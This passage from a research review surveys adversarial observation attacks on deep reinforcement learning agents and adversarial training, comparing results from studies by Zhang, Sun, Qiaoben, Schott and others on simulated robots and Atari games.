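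Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, used a procedure much like the 2017 one. They continued training an already trained Half-Cheetah agent under an observation attack that follows the critic's gradient through the actor, with an l2 budget. Agents trained at one attack strength did well at that strength but much worse at significantly weaker or stronger ones. Varying the strength at random during training gave broader robustness, and adjusting it to how much return the agent could still earn worked best.

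Fixed-strength training didn't carry over well even to other strengths of the same attack, which is a reason for caution about transfer to changed physics. The comparison with Pattanaik et al. isn't exact, because their attacker tries many step lengths up to the budget and doesn't always make the largest possible change. Schott and colleagues ran three seeds per setting and left attacks on the dynamics to future work.

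*Balancing Mixed Adversarial Perturbations* (Erdem, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Istanbul Technical University, tested how agents trained under observation attacks performed when the physics changed. All the agents used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm. One agent trained normally, one under random noise, one against an opponent that altered its observations and one against an opponent that altered its actions. Two "hybrid" agents faced both kinds of attack at once. The opponents were neural networks that learned to lower the agent's return, so the observation attack wasn't the worst-action attack.

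Erdem then scaled the mass in two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and running as a simulated cheetah, from a quarter of its normal value to twice that value. In a third task, in which a robotic finger spins a hinged object, Erdem scaled the damping over the same range. With normal physics and no attack, the agents trained under observation attacks were about as good as the normally trained ones:

| Task | Normal training | Training under observation attacks |
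|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 932.5 | 929.1 |
| Finger | 930.9 | 975.1 |
| Cheetah | 919.2 | 909.1 |

This makes the comparison cleaner than the 2017 one, because a large gap after a change in physics would be hard to attribute to general skill. All the methods tended to get worse as the physics moved away from normal. The hybrid agents coped moderately well with mild changes, but at the extremes they deteriorated more than the agents trained against a single kind of attack. Erdem concludes that training against altered actions and observations doesn't inherently make an agent robust to changes in dynamics.

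Erdem also found that robustness to altered actions seldom carried over to altered observations, or the reverse. False observations also do their damage by changing the action, but an agent that observes its true state can correct a wrong action at the next step, whereas one with false observations may have no sign that anything is wrong. An agent with a heavier cart also observes its true state, so training against altered actions is probably closer preparation for changed physics than training against false observations.

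Erdem's results are evidence against broad transfer, but they don't show that training under observation attacks is useless for coping with a changed environment. The hybrid agents had trained against a stronger combined attack, which may have made them specialise in resisting it. The results with changed physics appear only as plots, and Erdem's discussion doesn't compare the agent trained under observation attacks with the normally trained one, which would be the most direct test of the 2017 claim.

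## How have the attack and the training held up in later tests?

Other groups have tested the attack or the training by running their own versions, usually as a baseline for something new. Their papers mention no direct replication of the 2017 experiments and no code released by Pattanaik and colleagues. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) lists a code library called StateAdvDRL under the 2018 abstract, but that library belongs to Zhang and colleagues.

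Zhang and colleagues (2020), who corrected the DDPG gradient, tested both the attack and the training. They modelled observation attacks as a state-adversarial decision process, in which an adversary shows the agent an observation ŝ from an allowed set B(s) instead of the true state s.

### The attack on DDPG and PPO agents

Zhang and colleagues ran the attack test on DDPG agents that the original paper lacks, using five simulated tasks and taking repeated steps along the corrected gradient. They call this the critic attack, because it uses the agent's critic to look for the worst action. Unlike the original, it doesn't try many step lengths and check the value of each result. They compared it with random noise and with two attacks of their own, Robust Sarsa and the maximal-action-difference attack:

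| Task | No attack | Random noise | Critic attack | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 1487 | 1473 | 187 | 180 | 336 |
| Hopper | 3302 | 3086 | 2504 | 2745 | 606 |
| Inverted pendulum | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 92 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | −4.4 | −8.7 | −24.4 | −27.7 | −21.7 |
| Walker2d (two-legged robot) | 1870 | 1828 | 1301 | 1564 | 959 |

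The critic attack did severe damage to the ant and the arm, did moderate damage to the hopper and the walker, and had no effect on the pendulum. But the pendulum agent was not robust, since the Robust Sarsa attack cut its return to 92 with the same perturbation budget. The critic attack failed on the pendulum because the critic gave the attacker no useful direction for the perturbation.

The main weakness of relying on the agent's own critic is that the critic can be wrong about actions the agent rarely takes. A DDPG agent can still perform well with such a critic because it acts without the critic after training. If the inaccurate critic makes the attack weak, an evaluator may wrongly conclude that the agent is robust. A critic can also be too sensitive, predicting a large loss from a tiny change in the action when the real loss would be small.

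Robust Sarsa gets around this by learning a new Q-function for the finished agent. The attacker watches the agent run and trains a network to minimise

Σ [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ Σ max over â near a of [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]²,

where a′ is the action the agent actually takes in s′. The first sum makes the Q-values accurate for this agent, and the second penalises sudden changes in value between similar actions. The attacker then follows the corrected gradient as before. Without the penalty, the attack left the hopper with a return of 1362 instead of 606, and the pendulum with the full 1000. The comparison favours Robust Sarsa somewhat, because Zhang and colleagues tried several values of λ and kept the most damaging result.

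Robust Sarsa still searches for the action with the lowest Q-value. Its success therefore supports the idea behind the worst-action attack, but also shows that the agent's own critic can be unreliable for identifying the worst action. The maximal-action-difference attack uses no Q-values and searches for the observation that changes the agent's action the most, regardless of how bad the new action is.

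Zhang and colleagues also attacked agents trained with PPO. On the hopper, the return fell from 3168 to 1799 under the critic attack and to 779 under Robust Sarsa. But PPO has no Q-function, so for the critic attack they had to search for the observation with the lowest V(ŝ) instead, which they consider a poor substitute. The critic attack's result on PPO is therefore weak evidence about the original attack.

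### Why the lowest Q-value is a short-sighted target

Even with a better Q-function, the attack assumes that the agent will act normally after the current step. Suppose an agent can take a safe road with a Q-value of 10, cross a narrow bridge with a Q-value of 8, or stop and collect 4 (the figures are invented). A worst-action attacker makes it stop, because stopping has the lowest Q-value. But the bridge is worth 8 only if the agent crosses safely. An attacker who can interfere again can do more damage by sending the agent onto the bridge and then making it step off, which leaves it with nothing.

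*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying et al., 2021) calls this assumption "pessimistic" because the attacker underestimates the effect of its later perturbations. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues instead trained a separate policy to earn as little reward as possible, then perturbed the agent's observations to make it imitate that policy. A PPO-trained hopper earned a return of 112 under this attack, compared with 2090 under the critic attack.

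Finding the strongest attacker is itself a reinforcement learning problem, as Zhang and colleagues proved for any fixed agent. The attacker's "action" is the false observation ŝ, its reward is the negative of the agent's, and the next state follows

p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ)·p(s′ | s, a).

Because the agent is now part of the attacker's environment, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the attacker to plan ahead.

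Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) did this with PPO in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. Their ant robot earned a reward of 5687 without an attack, 4934 under the critic attack, 268 under Robust Sarsa and −872 under the learned attacker, which made it walk backwards. Because the agent was again trained with PPO, the comparison understates what the original attack might do with a proper Q-function. On two of their four robots, the critic attack did less damage than random noise.

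The same paper includes a small grid world in which the agent has no neural network. A learned attacker shifted the agent's observed position by one cell and repeatedly led it into a trap. A policy can therefore be fragile even when it is stored exactly in a table, though Pattanaik and colleagues had blamed "jerky" networks for the vulnerability of their DDQN agents.

Learning an attacker takes a lot of computation when observations are images, because it has to choose a change to every pixel. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) split the task in two with a method called PA-AD. A learned "director" chooses how the agent's behaviour should change, and a separate optimiser, the "actor", finds an observation that causes the change. Against a DQN agent, the director picks a target action at each step. This is close to the worst-action attack, but the director learns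 from experience which targets reduce the agent's later reward, instead of picking the action with the lowest Q-value.

Sun and colleagues tested PA-AD on DQN agents in seven Atari games, alongside the untargeted objective of Huang and colleagues and the worst-action objective. Each score is the average of 1,000 episodes:

| Game | No attack | Untargeted | Worst-action | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
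| Boxing | 96 | 53 | 88 | 19 |
| Pong | 21 | −10 | 14 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 46,278 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 0 |
| Freeway | 34 | 12 | 15 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 10,650 | 3,820 | 6,468 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 1,623 | 819 | 938 | 256 |
| Tutankham | 227 | 30 | 88 | 0 |

The worst-action attack did less damage than the untargeted one in six of the seven games, the opposite of the original ranking. An attacker with a tiny budget may find it easier to make the agent abandon its best action than to make it choose one particular bad action. Sun and colleagues describe their version as gradient descent, which was one of the weaker attacks in the original paper. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against the worst-action objective than against the original attack, which checked values repeatedly.

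Other tests gave more mixed results. Qiaoben and colleagues compared the same two objectives on DQN agents in four Atari games, with an l2 budget. With one gradient step, each objective did more damage in two games. With ten steps, the worst-action objective did more damage in three. They ran only five episodes per test, so small differences mean little. Together, the two studies give no reason to expect that aiming for the lowest Q-value will reliably beat the simpler attack.

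### Agents trained under the attack

Zhang and colleagues also trained DDPG agents under the critic attack, with either half or all of the training steps attacked. They trained 11 agents of each type and reported the one with the median score under its strongest attack:

| Training | Hopper, no attack | Hopper, strongest attack | Ant, no attack | Ant, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 3302 | 606 | 1487 | 142 |
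| Half of steps attacked | 2694 | 41 | 1522 | 31 |
| All steps attacked | 973 | 24 | 1082 | −52 |
| Smoothness penalty | 3068 | 1609 | 2186 | 2007 |

The unattacked scores for the half-attacked agents come from the paper's appendix. In all five tasks, the main results table gives these agents the same unattacked scores as the vanilla agents, almost certainly because of a copying error, so that row is not a reliable guide to how much the training lowers unattacked scores.

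Training under attack made both robots more vulnerable to the strongest attack, and it didn't reliably protect agents from the critic attack either. Agents trained with the critic attack at every step scored 62 on the hopper and 174 on the pendulum when they faced it again, while vanilla agents scored 2504 and 1000 under the same attack. The comparison is not quite fair, because each agent was attacked through its own critic and the vanilla agents' critics may have been less useful to the attacker. But the hopper agent also became worse at the task itself, as its return without an attack fell by more than two thirds.

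The smoothness penalty takes a different approach. The agent collects its experience without false observations, but its training loss includes a term proportional to

Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of ‖μ(s) − μ(ŝ)‖,

where μ(s) is the actor's action. This discourages the actor from responding very differently to similar observations, whether or not the critic considers the difference harmful. The scores in the table come from a version that estimates the maximum with noisy gradient steps. Another version calculates an upper bound on it.

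Zhang and colleagues justify the penalty with a proof that an attack can't reduce an agent's value by more than a constant times the largest change in its action probabilities. Like Russo and Proutiere's bound, this one is too loose to predict how well a smoother policy will do, so the experiments are better evidence.

Some of the poor results for adversarial training may come from how the group implemented it. In the 2020 paper, PPO agents that were attacked on half of their training steps earned only 174 on the hopper, even without an attack. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues again trained PPO agents under the critic attack, and the median agent earned 2755 on the hopper. Under the strongest attack, these agents still did worse than vanilla agents on the hopper (291 against 636) and the walker (733 against 1086). They did slightly better on the ant and clearly better on Half-Cheetah (447 against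 −660).

The 2021 paper also tested whether training against a stronger attacker works better. Its method alternates between training the agent and training a learned attacker. With the same type of network, the resulting agents did better than those trained under the critic attack on all four robots. On the walker, their return under the strongest attack was 2213, compared with 733. This supports Pattanaik and colleagues' assumption that a more damaging attack is more useful for training, at least when the goal is to resist attacks. Zhang and colleagues also found that agents did worse when they learned from the true state instead of the false observation, a choice that the 2017 pseudocode leaves open.

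Even these gains depend on which attacks an evaluator tries. An ant trained using PPO with the smoothness penalty kept a return of 2511 under the learned attacker of 2021, but Sun and colleagues reduced it to −1296 with PA-AD. An ant trained against PA-AD, with the penalty and a network with memory, earned 2986 under the same attack.

These results don't refute the original claim about training, because that claim was about changed physics and these papers test false observations. But if the original gains were real, the results suggest that they more likely came from practice at recovering from mistakes than from reduced sensitivity to small errors in the observation.

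### How strong should the training attack be?

An attack can be too strong for an agent to learn from. Schott and colleagues give the example of a narrow bridge that an agent has to cross to reach its goal. If the attacker corrupts everything the agent sees while it is on the bridge, the agent can't learn to cross, however long it trains. It either gets no reward from which to learn which actions are better, or learns to avoid the bridge altogether. The same perturbation might be harmless in open ground. This problem could explain why agents did so badly when every training step was attacked, though Schott and colleagues didn't examine those agents.

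They trained against the corrected form of the critic attack, but adjusted the length of the step so that a chosen share α of the return at stake remained achievable. If the best possible return from a given state and action is 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst attack, α = 0.6 requires that the agent can still earn at least

20 + 0.6 × (100 − 20) = 68.

Calculating this exactly would require the best policy for every attack, so they estimate it with a network that predicts the return of a recent copy of the agent at each attack strength. On Half-Cheetah, values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well over a wide range of attack strengths, and 0.6 worked best. The agent trained with α = 0.6 also earned a higher return when not attacked than agents trained at fixed or random strengths. The worst-action attack is still useful for training in 2026, with its strength adjusted to the agent's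 situation.

Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, offer another explanation of why strong attackers harm training. They consider only false observations that leave the best action unchanged. The same policy is then optimal with and without an attack, so in principle a policy can be robust without losing any return. But training improves a policy in small steps and can stop at a policy that no small step improves. They argue that the strongest attacker creates many such stopping points, where the policy is robust but has a low return.

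In their experiments, training against a strong attacker reduced the unattacked return by 32% on the hopper, 56% on the walker, 68% on the ant and 72% on Half-Cheetah, but it raised the ant's return under the strongest attack from −3107 to 1648. Their method, BARPO, adjusts the attacker's strength during training, and they report that it consistently outperformed training against the strongest attacker.

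The same experiments show that testing only with the critic attack can make the more fragile agent look better. Under that attack, the ordinary agents earned more than the adversarially trained ones on three of the four robots. The ordinary ant, for example, earned 4696, while the adversarially trained ant earned 1976. Under the strongest attack, the adversarially trained agents did better on all four robots.

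### The 2026 benchmarks

Mohan and colleagues built the RoAd-RL benchmark to make such tests easier to compare, but it doesn't include the worst-action attack, and they left adversarial training to future work. They attacked six trained agents on Lunar Lander and a motorway driving task, using FGSM, a multi-step version of it, and an attack that changes only the most influential inputs. As defences, they tried filters that clean up each observation before it reaches the agent. With an unattacked condition and eight defence settings, they tested 192 combinations over 115,200 episodes.

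Each combination of attack and defence has a score, which is the average return over a range of attack budgets divided by the return with neither attack nor defence. An agent trained on Lunar Lander with soft actor-critic, a successor to DDPG, scored 0.59 under the multi-step attack. Averaging the last three observations raised this to 0.75. Other filters lowered scores more than the attacks did. A DQN agent scored 0.79 under FGSM, but −2.02 when a detector replaced suspicious observations with earlier ones.

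The attacks hardly affected the driving agents, but that doesn't necessarily mean the agents were robust. One of them scored exactly 1.000 under every attack with every defence, possibly because its actions barely depended on what it observed. On Lunar Lander, the PPO agent's score rose under attack, which Mohan and colleagues attribute to the agent having been poor to begin with.

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind the 2020 paper) tests agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will develop. The agents see images, summarise them in an internal state that carries over from one step to the next, and learn partly from runs simulated by the world model. The benchmark covers four such agents on 20 robot tasks, with five attack objectives that target the agent's choice of action, its uncertainty about that choice,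 its value estimate, its internal state and its predictions.

Attacks on the value estimate, the internal state or the predictions could do as much damage as attacks aimed directly at the action. In these agents, a false image also alters the internal state, so it can affect both current and later decisions. Perturbations were especially harmful when they came early in an episode or were frequent. Filters such as compression and smoothing gave little protection once the attacker took them into account. Mohan and colleagues didn't test this in their benchmark.
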